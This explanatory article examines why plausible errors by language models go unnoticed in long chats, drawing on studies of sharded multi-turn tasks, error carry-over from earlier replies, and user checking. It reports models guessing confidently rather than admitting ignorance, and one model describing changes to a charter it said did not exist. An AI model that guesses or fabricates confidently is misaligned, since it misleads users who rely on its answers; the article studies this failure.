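# Why plausible errors go unnoticed in long conversations with language models

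## What a plausible error is and what it takes to notice one

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models sometimes make plausible errors, which are wrong statements or steps that have the form, tone and detail of correct ones, so a reader cannot detect them by reading alone. A wrong date in a well-written sentence is a plausible error, but a misspelt word is not, because anyone can see it.

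People often exchange dozens of messages with a chatbot, and an error near the start can affect everything after it. A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply. The conversation history is all the earlier messages, including the model's replies.

### How a model produces a reply

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text until it assigns high probability to similar text. To produce a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete.

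The model keeps no memory of the conversation between turns. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells developers that each request is "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the chat software resends the earlier messages, including the model's own replies, followed by the new question. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also says that every message and reply stays in the context window (the text that the model can process at once) as the conversation grows. The reply at turn 9 therefore depends on the reply at turn 3 as well as on what the user typed, and this basic procedure doesn't check old replies before resending them.

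*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for why a wrong reply can be as fluent as a right one. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has learned the patterns well can still give a wrong date in a well-formed sentence.

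The formal version starts from the task of sorting plausible texts into valid ones and errors. Any language model can be used as a sorter by counting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the sorter's misclassification rate, minus some correction terms that are usually small. The sorter cannot do well on birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

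Developers then refine the model in a second stage, where Kalai and colleagues argue that incentives favor guessing. Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They think such errors are avoidable, since a model could decline to answer whenever it lacked the fact, but a developer who wants high scores has little reason to build such a model.

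### A mistake at turn 3

Suppose a user is planning a department's spending with a chatbot. At turn 3 the user asks what happens to a cost of 50,000 that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The model replies that the two changes cancel out and the cost is back at 50,000. The correct figure is 48,000, because the rise takes the cost to 60,000 and the fall then removes 20% of that, which is 12,000. In general, two successive fractional changes *a* and *b* have a net effect of *a* + *b* + *ab*. With 0.2 and −0.2, the first two terms cancel and the third leaves a net decrease of 4%.

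At turn 9 the user asks for the cost per head among 40 staff. The model divides 50,000 by 40 and gives 1,250, but the correct total is 48,000, so the answer should be 1,200. At turn 12 the user mentions a budget of 49,000, and the model reports a shortfall of 1,000 when the department has 1,000 to spare.

The division at turn 9 and the subtraction at turn 12 are both correct. Each passes a local check, which compares one step with the step before it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of correctness separately from the correctness of the whole task. Its "turn accuracy" counts a turn as correct if it follows properly from the previous state, even when that state was already wrong, while its "task accuracy" requires that no mistake occurred anywhere. The budget conversation has only one bad turn under turn accuracy, but it fails on task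 accuracy from turn 3 onward.

Something similar happens outside invented examples. In multi-turn mathematics problems, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found cases where a detail the model made up in an early turn carried through several later turns and led to a wrong answer. How often this happens depends heavily on the conversations studied. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, traced 70% to 90% of wrong final answers to earlier replies, but they chose problems that the model could usually solve when given all the information at once, which made new mistakes less likely. They also relied on another model, GPT-4o, to classify the causes. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) studied healthcare professionals who queried a database by chatting with a model. About a quarter of the 52 incorrect turns reflected errors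 that had spread from one turn to another. The sample is small, but it is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

### What a reader needs in order to catch it

To catch the mistake in the budget, the user needs a reason to doubt the figure, the knowledge and time to test it, and a way to return to turn 3. If any one of these is missing, the error usually goes unnoticed.

The knowledge needed to notice the mistake at turn 3 is less common than one might expect, because people make the same mistake. In *When Two Plus Two Is Not Equal to Four* (2007), Chen and Rao gave 255 marketing students successive percentage changes and asked for the net effect. About 59% added the percentages, and 26% chose the correct answer. A user who adds percentages would check the reply at turn 3, get a net change of zero and conclude that the model was right.

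Some of these students could have done better with more effort. In a second experiment, Chen and Rao offered half of the participants $2 for the correct answer, and 26% of that group added the percentages, compared with 44% of the rest. Easier numbers had a similar effect. But many people hope to save effort by using a chatbot, and double-checking can use up the hours that the tool saved, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). In a long conversation, the work of checking grows with every turn, since the user does not know in advance which turn is wrong.

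Knowledge and time don't help someone who sees nothing to check. Chen and Rao gave 46 students price changes of 70% and 45%. When both changes were increases, half of the students made the mistake of adding them. When both were decreases, adding them produced an impossible price cut of 115%, and only 18% made the mistake. The groups were small, but the difference is large. A cost that returns to exactly 50,000 is not obviously impossible and, if anything, looks tidy.

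Readers may be even less careful when output looks polished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) compared conversations in which Claude produced a document, code or other finished-looking output with conversations in which it did not. Users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning when Claude produced such output. The comparison covers 9,830 conversations but shows only a correlation, and some users may have tested the output outside the chat, where Anthropic could not see it.

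*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller study, in which three people rated chatbot answers over three rounds. The raters tended to reward long answers with many references, whether or not the references were any good. In one case, Gemini correctly replied that a UNESCO charter named in the question did not exist, then listed changes to it or around it anyway. None of the raters reported the problem, though all three belonged to the research team and knew what the study was for, which gave them more reason for suspicion than most readers. Three people are too few to support a general rate.

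Once the user doubts the figure, it matters whether they can trace it back to turn 3. If an invoice comes to 1,200 per head, the user knows that 1,250 is wrong but not why. The mistake could be in the headcount, the division or the original price. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) studies this problem for a different kind of error, in which the model misreads what the user wants. A user who rejects a proposal knows that it is wrong but not which earlier misreading led to it. They can start again and lose the good information along with the bad, or carry on and keep both. The paper's software estimates the probability that the model went wrong at each earlier step. In a controlled test with many errors, it ranked a faulty step first in 74.4% of failed conversations, against 62.8% for the best alternative method. Although it was built for this search and had a complete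 record of the steps, it still ranked the wrong step first about a quarter of the time.

In a very long conversation, turn 3 may also disappear from the model's input. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages, and Anthropic's *Compaction* page describes a feature that replaces earlier messages with a summary written by the model. That summary could easily keep the figure of 50,000 but omit the calculation behind it.

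### Error rate, detection and adoption

Discussions of unreliable chatbots often don't distinguish between how often the model errs, how often the user notices and how often the user acts on the error, though these rates can differ widely.

The error rate is the share of the model's replies that contain an error. It measures the model's performance on a given set of tasks, regardless of the user. The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of errors that people flag. A person could reach a detection rate of 100% by flagging everything, so researchers also need the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that people flag. Signal detection theory supplies measures that combine the two rates. Adoption means accepting the model's answer as one's own, whether or not one has checked it, and does no harm when the answer is correct.

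A user can detect an error without correcting it. In the budget example, one user might suspect that the 1,250 is wrong but leave it in the spreadsheet because the deadline is in an hour. Another might never notice the error but cancel the project for unrelated reasons, so the error has no effect.

A lower error rate can also hide a drop in the share of errors that users catch. Suppose a model errs in 5% of turns and its users catch 40% of the errors, which leaves 3 unnoticed errors per 100 turns. A better model errs in only 2.5% of turns, but its users trust it so much that they stop checking, so they miss all 2.5 errors per 100 turns. The better model makes half as many errors, but the number that go unnoticed falls by only a sixth.

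### How unnoticed errors add up

A short formula shows why length matters. Let *p* be the probability that a turn contains an error, and *d* the probability that the user catches an error when there is one. An error then slips past in any one turn with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and the turn is free of unnoticed errors with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *d*). For *n* turns in a row to be free of them, this must happen *n* times. The chance of at least one unnoticed error is therefore

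1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*

With *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.4, this comes to about 46% after 20 turns and 78% after 50. The table keeps *p* at 0.05 and varies the user's vigilance.

| Turns | User catches no errors | User catches 40% | User catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 26% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 46% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 78% | 39% |

These inputs are illustrative. Real error and detection rates vary widely with the model, the task and the person. The formula also leaves out adoption, so it gives the chance that an error goes unnoticed, not the chance that it does damage.

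Its biggest simplification is to treat errors as independent. In real conversations, later replies build on earlier ones, so the true figure can be higher or lower.

If errors come in clusters, the same number of errors falls on fewer conversations, so any given conversation is less likely to contain one. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024) gives an example from a system in which one model questions another and comments on its answers. If errors in the feedback were independent, the share of conversations with only correct feedback should have dropped by about 9% by the second turn and 18% by the third. The measured drops were 1.6% and 4%.

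Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, also found that errors cluster when they gave models real patients' questions from an online forum. GPT-5 answered wrongly 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a correct one. Some patients' cases may be hard from start to finish, so the first error may not have caused the second. When Munnangi and Savage replaced the model's earlier replies with physicians' answers, GPT-5 did somewhat worse on the later questions.

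The formula gives too low a figure if errors become more frequent as the conversation goes on, as several experiments have found. Sinha and colleagues tested one possible cause by having models keep a running total, adding one number per turn, and planting wrong totals in the conversation history. The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurately the models added at turn 100, and this was true even of very large models. Qwen3 models that generate reasoning before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But the experiment measured turn accuracy, which gives credit for a correct addition to a wrong total. The result therefore shows that these models make no extra slips after a bad history, but not that they would go back and correct the 50,000.

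Detection is not independent from turn to turn either. A user who accepted the wrong figure at turn 3 does not get another 40% chance of catching it at turn 9, because the division at turn 9 is correct and checking it doesn't reveal the earlier error. The formula counts one unnoticed error in the budget conversation, but the user has three wrong figures by turn 12.

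## How accuracy falls when a task is spread over several turns

People rarely tell a chatbot everything it needs in the first message. Someone who wants a list of large stores may ask for the list, then define "large", then say they only need the names. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same tasks with the information given in one message or spread over several. Scores were on average 39% lower when it was spread out. The code is public on Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page, and several later studies reuse the tasks.

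### How the experiment works

The researchers split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces called shards. In one mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. Eight snowballs melt per hour, so he gains 12 per hour and needs five hours. In the sharded version, the first shard is the question of when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight. Four more shards add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

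A language model first splits each instruction into segments and rewrites each segment as a "shard", something a person might say. The first shard gives the overall goal, and the others can be understood in any order. The researchers discard instructions that yield fewer than three segments. They then run each remaining problem ten times in its original wording, ten times with the shards listed together, and ten times with the list shuffled. They keep a problem only if the scores for both lists are at least 80% of the score for the original wording, since a lower score suggests that splitting the instruction lost information. Two of the researchers also review every sharded instruction by hand.

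In most of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It has all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation. If the tested model asks whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user can answer with the shard about melting. Nobody tells the tested model that the information will come in pieces. After each reply, the software checks whether the model has attempted an answer and, if so, scores it. The conversation ends at the first correct answer or when the shards run out, and the best attempt counts. This rule favors the sharded version, because a task in five shards allows up to five attempts and even a lucky early guess gets full credit.

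The researchers inspected conversations by hand and found that the simulation itself had made mistakes in fewer than 5% of them, and mistakes that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

The main comparison uses three conditions. In the "full" condition, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In the "concat" condition, it gets all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. In the "sharded" condition, it gets them over several turns. The gap between full and concat therefore measures the effect of rewording the instruction as shards, and the gap between concat and sharded measures the effect of spreading the task over turns.

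### The size of the drop

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions per task. They ran each instruction ten times per model in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse on every task in the sharded condition than in the full condition. The table gives the scores of GPT-4.1, which was among the strongest.

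| Task | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Writing commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of many documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, concat scores averaged 95.1% of full scores and sharded scores averaged about 61% of full scores, so rewording explains only a small part of the loss.

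The 39% is a relative drop, calculated by comparing each model's sharded score on a task with its own full score and averaging the results, so a typical loss takes a score of 90 to about 55. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), the preprint of the same paper, gave 39% in the abstract and 35% in a figure. Both the preprint and the conference version also mention a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative drop of only 28%. That fall cannot be an average over all six tasks, since no model reached 55% on captions in the full condition. The 39% in the conference version matches its table of results.

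These conversations were short, with most tasks fitting within 8,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), well within what the models could handle. In a separate test, the researchers merged the eight shards of each of 31 instructions into fewer, larger pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already much less dependable when the same information came in two messages instead of one.

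### Best runs and worst runs

A model's average score can fall because it can no longer do some tasks, or because it now does them only some of the time. Laban and colleagues separate these possibilities by running each instruction ten times and calculating two measures, which they then average over all instructions. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of an instruction's scores, roughly the model's best performance. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, roughly the gap between its best and worst runs.

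Their example has ten instructions with ten runs each, where a run scores either 100 or 0.

| Results | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: nine instructions always right, one always wrong | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Sharded, case A: six always right, four always wrong | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Sharded, case B: nine right in six or seven runs out of ten, one always wrong | 60 | 90 | 90 |

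Both sharded cases have the same average. In case A the model can no longer do three of the tasks at all. In case B it can still do everything it could do before, but not reliably.

The real results were closer to case B. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. With full instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83 at the 90th percentile and 70 at the 10th. With sharded instructions it scored 71 and 20, so the gap grew from 13 points to about 50.

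The 112% is the growth of this gap, though some news reports wrongly described it as a rise in the error rate. The error rate can change by a very different amount. If accuracy falls from 90% to 65%, the error rate rises from 10% to 35%, an increase of 250%.

High unreliability makes errors harder to notice because a user normally sees only one run. Someone who got a correct database query from a conversation last week has a reason to trust the next query, even though the model may get it wrong when given almost the same messages.

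Making the model less random doesn't solve the problem. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less probable piece of text. Lowering it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 with full instructions, but with sharded instructions unreliability stayed at about 30 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change every reply after it.

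### What goes wrong, and what the user sees of it

Suppose the user's first message is "Let's find large stores", as in one of the sharded database tasks. The model could ask what "large" means, which would show the user that the request was incomplete. It could also assume that "large" refers to floor area and write a complete query. The user meant stores with more products than average, but the query looks finished, so the missing detail is harder to notice.

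Laban and colleagues found that models scored lower when they attempted an answer early in the conversation. In the Python and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The researchers could not make this comparison for the other four tasks, because the models nearly always attempted an answer in the first turn. The finding is a correlation, and part of the difference may come from the problems themselves, if models also guess earlier on harder ones.

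Once a wrong answer is in the conversation history, the model tends to revise it when it should start over. The evidence is indirect and comes from answer length. Each new attempt tended to be longer than the last, and final attempts were 20% to 300% longer than answers produced when the whole task was given in one message. Even correct programs were 27% longer, which suggests they contained leftovers from earlier attempts.

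A leftover from an earlier answer is easy to miss. When the user explains that "large" refers to the number of products, they are likely to check whether the query now counts products. It does, but it may still contain the old condition on floor area, in a line that the user has already read and accepted. The query then returns a list of real store names that looks right but leaves some stores out.

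The models also made less use of what the user said in the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user provides new documents at each turn and the model updates its summary. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations pointed to documents from that turn and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. A summary that skips the third batch can read just as well as one that includes it, so the reader would have to count the citations to notice the omission.

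Conversations with longer replies scored lower in five of the six tasks. Across all six, the 20% of conversations with the shortest replies averaged 40.7, and the 20% with the longest averaged 35.6. Laban and colleagues suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later treats as things the user said. This may be why o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, lost about as much accuracy as the other models, since their replies were 33% longer on average. A long reply also gives the user more to read and more places where an assumption can sit among correct statements.

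### Testing the explanation

If accuracy falls because models build on wrong early answers, it should hold up when each turn can stand alone. Laban and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document to translate two sentences at a time. The models did about as well as when they got the whole text at once. New sentences add to a translation without requiring changes to the earlier part, so an early reply can do little harm.

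Other tasks show the same contrast. *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) tested whether models told to answer in at most five sentences would still do so when later asked a question that invited a long answer. GPT-4o kept to the limit 96% of the time when the rule and the question came in one message, but 63% of the time when other topics came in between. Its accuracy at picking the right tool for each request fell only from 100% in a single message to 99% over several turns. Across models, accuracy at picking tools showed no clear trend between 6 and 15 turns, but it fell from 98% when a conversation involved two tools to 64% when it involved five. The number of turns seems to matter less than how many things the model has to tell apart.

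A rival account puts the blame on a misunderstanding between user and model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can still do the tasks but misjudge what the user wants. They split the probability of a response *R* to a conversation *C* into two parts, summed over everything the user might intend (*I*):

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*)

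A model's chance of giving a particular response depends on how likely it is to infer the user's intent from the conversation and how likely it is to give that response once it knows the intent. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% with full instructions and 48.5% when the instructions were split over several turns. If splitting them affected only how often the model inferred the intent, and a wrong reading never led to a right answer, GPT-5.2 must have understood the user about 52% of the time. Liu and colleagues think that a model fills the gaps with what an average user would want, and that guessing early is a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasive replies.

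To test this, they put a second model, called a mediator, between the user and the first model. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, following rules drawn from a few earlier failures. GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 53.6% to 73.9%. A tool that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5%, which suggests that forgetting was not the main problem.

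These results are good evidence that much of the ability is intact. Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models can't close the gap, because the information needed to identify the user's intent is missing from the conversation. That claim is less well supported, at least for these tasks. By the last turn the simulated user has revealed every shard, and the mediator works from the same conversation with only some general rules added. With the mediator, the model also receives a clearer request and no longer sees its own earlier replies, so the improvement could come from either change.

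*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* comes closer to isolating the second change. For 103 of the sharded mathematics problems, the researchers replaced each of the model's past replies with a short placeholder and left the user's messages unchanged. Accuracy partly recovered. The request was no clearer than before, so this gain must come from removing the replies. In one case, flawed reasoning from earlier turns had led a model to conclude that the problem was impossible.

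The researchers also looked at real conversations. They had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies and used another model to flag those that carried over something harmful from an earlier reply. It flagged 14.3% of the replies, in 59 of 150 conversations. In one example, the user asked for a different way to display data, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old one.

When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again, the carry-over disappeared from all 96 flagged replies they retested. The length of the history was therefore not the cause. The test was easy to pass, though, because some of the flagged errors might have gone away on any second attempt, and a model can't carry over a setting that is no longer in the history.

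In the real conversations, discarding the chatbot's old replies lowered the quality of its answers somewhat, because users often refer back to earlier replies. Chatbots therefore shouldn't always discard them. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping it in full. About 36% of the later user messages made sense without any earlier context, so early errors have fewer chances to spread in ordinary chats than in sharded tasks.

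The two accounts fit together fairly well. A wrong guess about what the user wants starts the problem, and having that guess in the history keeps it going. Neither account fully explains the loss, since GPT-5.2 with a mediator still scored 20 points lower than it did with full instructions.

### When the model can look things up

Many chatbots now search documents before they answer, which might help them stay accurate. Handa and Azad (2026) tested this in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* with 750 questions that each require several facts. They ran ten models with seven search methods, and without any search, in 1.5 million simulated conversations. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its words overlapped with the correct answer.

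When the search used everything the user had said so far, scores fell by 5.1 points on average, or 11.7%. The gap between best and worst runs grew by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. These changes are smaller than in Laban and colleagues' experiment but follow the same pattern.

One model, Gemma-4-31B, lost only 0.7 points on average, so a large loss is not inevitable. It ended up level with Llama-3.3-70B, which had started 5.1 points ahead. But Gemma's unreliability nearly doubled, meaning its runs varied more than before.

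The causes also differed from those in Laban and colleagues' tasks, where rewording explained little of the loss. Averaged over the seven search methods, listing the shards in one message lowered scores by 5.8 points compared with the original question, and spreading them over turns then raised scores by 0.6, so rewording accounts for the entire average loss. A search engine finds different documents when given different words, and a conversation gives it several chances to find what it missed. But Handa and Azad also compared cases where both versions of a question had retrieved every document needed. The conversations still scored 11.6 points lower, so the models had trouble combining facts that arrived at different times. A user who checks the sources in such a conversation would find the right documents and might reasonably trust the answer.

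### Newer models

Most of the models in the original experiment are now old. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tested five models with full instructions and with instructions sharded over several turns. Sharding lowered accuracy by 13.7 points for Luna, 16.4 for Grok, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek and 22.4 for Qwen. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, lost less than DeepSeek and Qwen, so newer models don't necessarily lose less accuracy. The models that scored highest with full instructions did not always lose the least.

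*ToolTurns* (2026) used follow-up requests instead of shards. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the second follow-up, and GPT-5.4-mini lost 2.1 points. The researchers warn that these drops do not isolate the effect of conversation, because the grading model could not see evidence gathered for earlier requests and may have marked down answers that correctly reused it.

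Recent models lose an estimated 10 to 20 points of accuracy when a task arrives in pieces and each piece changes the whole answer, but GPT-5.2 lost 44 points in Liu and colleagues' tests. The loss is often small when later messages only add to what came before. The newest models tested were GPT-5.6 Luna, which Handa and Azad included, and Opus 4.8. Newer models have come out since.

### Starting again or repairing the conversation

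Laban and colleagues advise users to open a new chat and put everything they have said into one message. Both steps seem to help. At the end of sharded conversations on four tasks, the simulated user told GPT-4o that its earlier answers were wrong and restated every shard. GPT-4o's average rose from 59.1 to 76.6. When it got the same list of shards in a new chat, it scored 90.9. The model had all the information both times, so the remaining 14-point gap is probably due to the old attempts being left in view.

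Milder measures helped less. Repeating all the earlier shards at every turn brought GPT-4o's score to 65.3. Telling the model that information might be missing and that it could ask questions brought the score only to 60.2.

A user can also have the chatbot write the summary for the new chat. This saves effort, but the summary may include the model's own assumptions along with what the user said. In the stores example, the user would need to check that the summary contains nothing about floor area.

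The alternative is to find the turn that went wrong and keep the rest. Software by Morosini and colleagues searches for the step at which the model misread the user. It starts from a list of everything the user might want, such as all available flights. When the user rejects a proposal, the software estimates how probable each remaining option is. It then scores each of the model's earlier interpretations by adding up the probabilities of the options it ruled out.

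Suppose two evening flights now have probabilities of 60% and 30%, and a morning flight has 10%. If the model misread "not before 6 p.m." as "before 6 p.m.", that reading ruled out both evening flights, so its score is 90%, the sum of their probabilities. A reading that ruled out only the morning flight scores 10%. The software discards readings with high scores, asks the user to confirm those with middling scores, and keeps the rest.

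In guessing games with freely worded questions, the software took 8.1 further interactions on average to reach the right answer, compared with 20.2 for checking the most recent readings first and 41.8 for starting from scratch. Starting from scratch took the longest because it discarded almost everything the user had said. A user who restates it all in a new chat avoids this problem. Asking the model to find its own misreadings also worked less well than the software, perhaps because whatever caused a misreading also affects the model's attempt to diagnose it. The software's method needs a complete list of possible goals, so it suits flight bookings better than essays.

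It also needs a user who rejects the proposal. The same goes for opening a new chat if the user does so only after noticing a problem. But a new chat can also reveal a problem. Suppose a model gets a task right in 60% of runs, and a user runs it twice in separate chats. If the runs are independent, exactly one answer will be right 48% of the time, and the disagreement gives the user a reason to look closer even if they don't know the correct answer. Both answers will be wrong 16% of the time, and if they also match, the user will probably be more confident than before.

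## Wrong answers that stay coherent over a hundred turns

In the sharding experiments, a conversation ends after a handful of turns, once the user has revealed the last piece of the task. Many real conversations are much longer. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, followed conversations for 100 turns and tested whether the replies showed any sign that the model had gone wrong. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 within 20 turns, while measures of the replies' consistency and coherence changed far less.

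### The same problems with and without earlier replies

Şenol began with a shorter study of how a model's own replies affect its accuracy. Three models worked through 48 of the sharded mathematics problems, each spread over four to nine turns. They did every problem in two versions, one where the model saw the whole conversation, including its own replies, and one where it saw only the user's messages.

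GPT-4o-mini solved 43 of the 48 problems (89.6%) without its earlier replies and 33 (68.8%) with them. It solved twelve problems only without the replies and two only with them. A split this uneven would be unlikely if the replies made no difference (p = 0.026, corrected for testing three models). With their earlier replies, Mistral-7B fell from 17 problems to 3 and Llama-4 Scout fell from 46 to 41, though Scout's drop could be chance.

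Many of Mistral-7B's failures would have been easy to notice. When the context included its own earlier replies, its output at the last turn tended to be a request for more information, even though it already had everything it needed.

Removing the replies also shortens the text the model reads, so this comparison doesn't prove that the content of the replies caused the harm. The effect varies a lot between tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* replaced the model's past replies with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 sharded conversations and had the model answer the last message again. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by only 0.027 on average. They rose by 0.223 when the task was to write commands for other software but fell by 0.133 when it was to write Python functions, perhaps because the earlier replies contained code the model still needed.

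In the tasks with a single right answer, the replacement fixed about half of the failed conversations and caused about 15% of the successful ones to fail. Some of these results would have changed on a second attempt anyway. The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong, and at least one replacement improved the result in 151 of them. Replacing an early reply was about as likely to help as replacing a recent one, so a user looking for the bad turn can't assume it was recent.

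### A wrong stock figure

For the long conversations, Şenol built a test called CDR-Stream, in which every turn has an exact answer. Each conversation is about a budget, the stock in several warehouses, the liquids in a laboratory or a chain of project milestones. At every turn the user reports events, such as deliveries, transfers or corrections, and asks a question about the current state. A conventional program keeps the true record and calculates the right answer.

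In Şenol's example, the user says at turn 7 that warehouse B received 40 crates of part X, and asks at turn 8 how many it now holds. Suppose it held 30 before, so the answer is 70. The model overlooks an earlier correction and includes 10 crates that went to another warehouse, so it answers 80. At turn 12 the user reports that 15 crates have left and asks again. If the model starts from its last figure, it subtracts 15 from 80 and gets 65, when the warehouse holds 55. The subtraction is correct, and nothing in the conversation marks the 80 as wrong. If the user then asks whether the warehouse can fill an order for 60 crates, the model will wrongly say yes.

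Accuracy could also fall because later questions are harder. To control for this, Şenol defined 12 difficulty levels, based on features such as the number of events per turn and the number of distracting sentences, and matched them to each model's accuracy on single questions. Some conversations stayed at an easy level, and others became harder at set points. Each model went through 30 conversations twice, once with the full history and once with a correct summary of the current state instead. The table gives the share of correct answers.

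| Model | History, turns 1–5 | History, turns 6–20 | History, turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Accuracy fell sharply even in the conversations that stayed easy. After turn 20, the models got 10% to 14% of answers right when given the full history and 82% to 86% when given the summary.

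It is unclear how much of the collapse comes from inherited figures like the 80. By turn 20 the model has more text to read, more updates to combine and more of its own errors in the conversation. Şenol did not run the long conversations with only the model's replies removed, which would have helped separate these causes. In principle, the model could ignore its earlier answers and count again from turn 1, since the user's messages are all still there.

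The models are also weak by current standards, partly because the test needs questions that a model sometimes gets wrong even when each is asked on its own. Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model, did too well for this test even at the hardest levels, and Şenol notes that testing the strongest models would require harder questions.

### Three scores that miss the error

Someone using a stock assistant doesn't have the right answers to check its replies against, so Şenol tested three scores that a program can compute from the replies alone. The scores run from 0 to 1 and come from an earlier work, *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026).

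Consistency measures whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. The program has the model answer the same turn several times from the same history and calculates the share of answer pairs that match. Three answers make three pairs, so 65, 65 and 65 score 1, while 65, 65 and 55 score one third.

Stability measures how similar the full texts of those repeated replies are. It uses BERTScore, which compares meaning, so two replies can score high even if their wording differs a little.

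The coherence score covers a single reply. The program splits the reply into sentences and gives each neighboring pair to a small language model trained to recognize contradictions. In the original version, the score is one minus the share of pairs that this model labels contradictory. A one-sentence reply automatically scores 1.

None of these calculations uses the correct answer. Suppose the model says three times that warehouse B held 80 crates, 15 left and 65 remain. The three answers match, the texts are nearly identical, and no sentence contradicts the next. The reply could score close to 1 on all three measures even though the warehouse holds 55 crates. Finding the mistake would require comparing the 80 with what the user said several turns earlier, but the scores use only the replies.

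The next table shows how GPT-4o-mini's scores changed with the full history.

| Score | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency fell only after most of the accuracy was gone. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. By the end, 64% of pairs matched, but only 8% of answers were right. Both answers could be right in at most 8% of pairs, so at least seven out of eight matching pairs agreed on a wrong answer.

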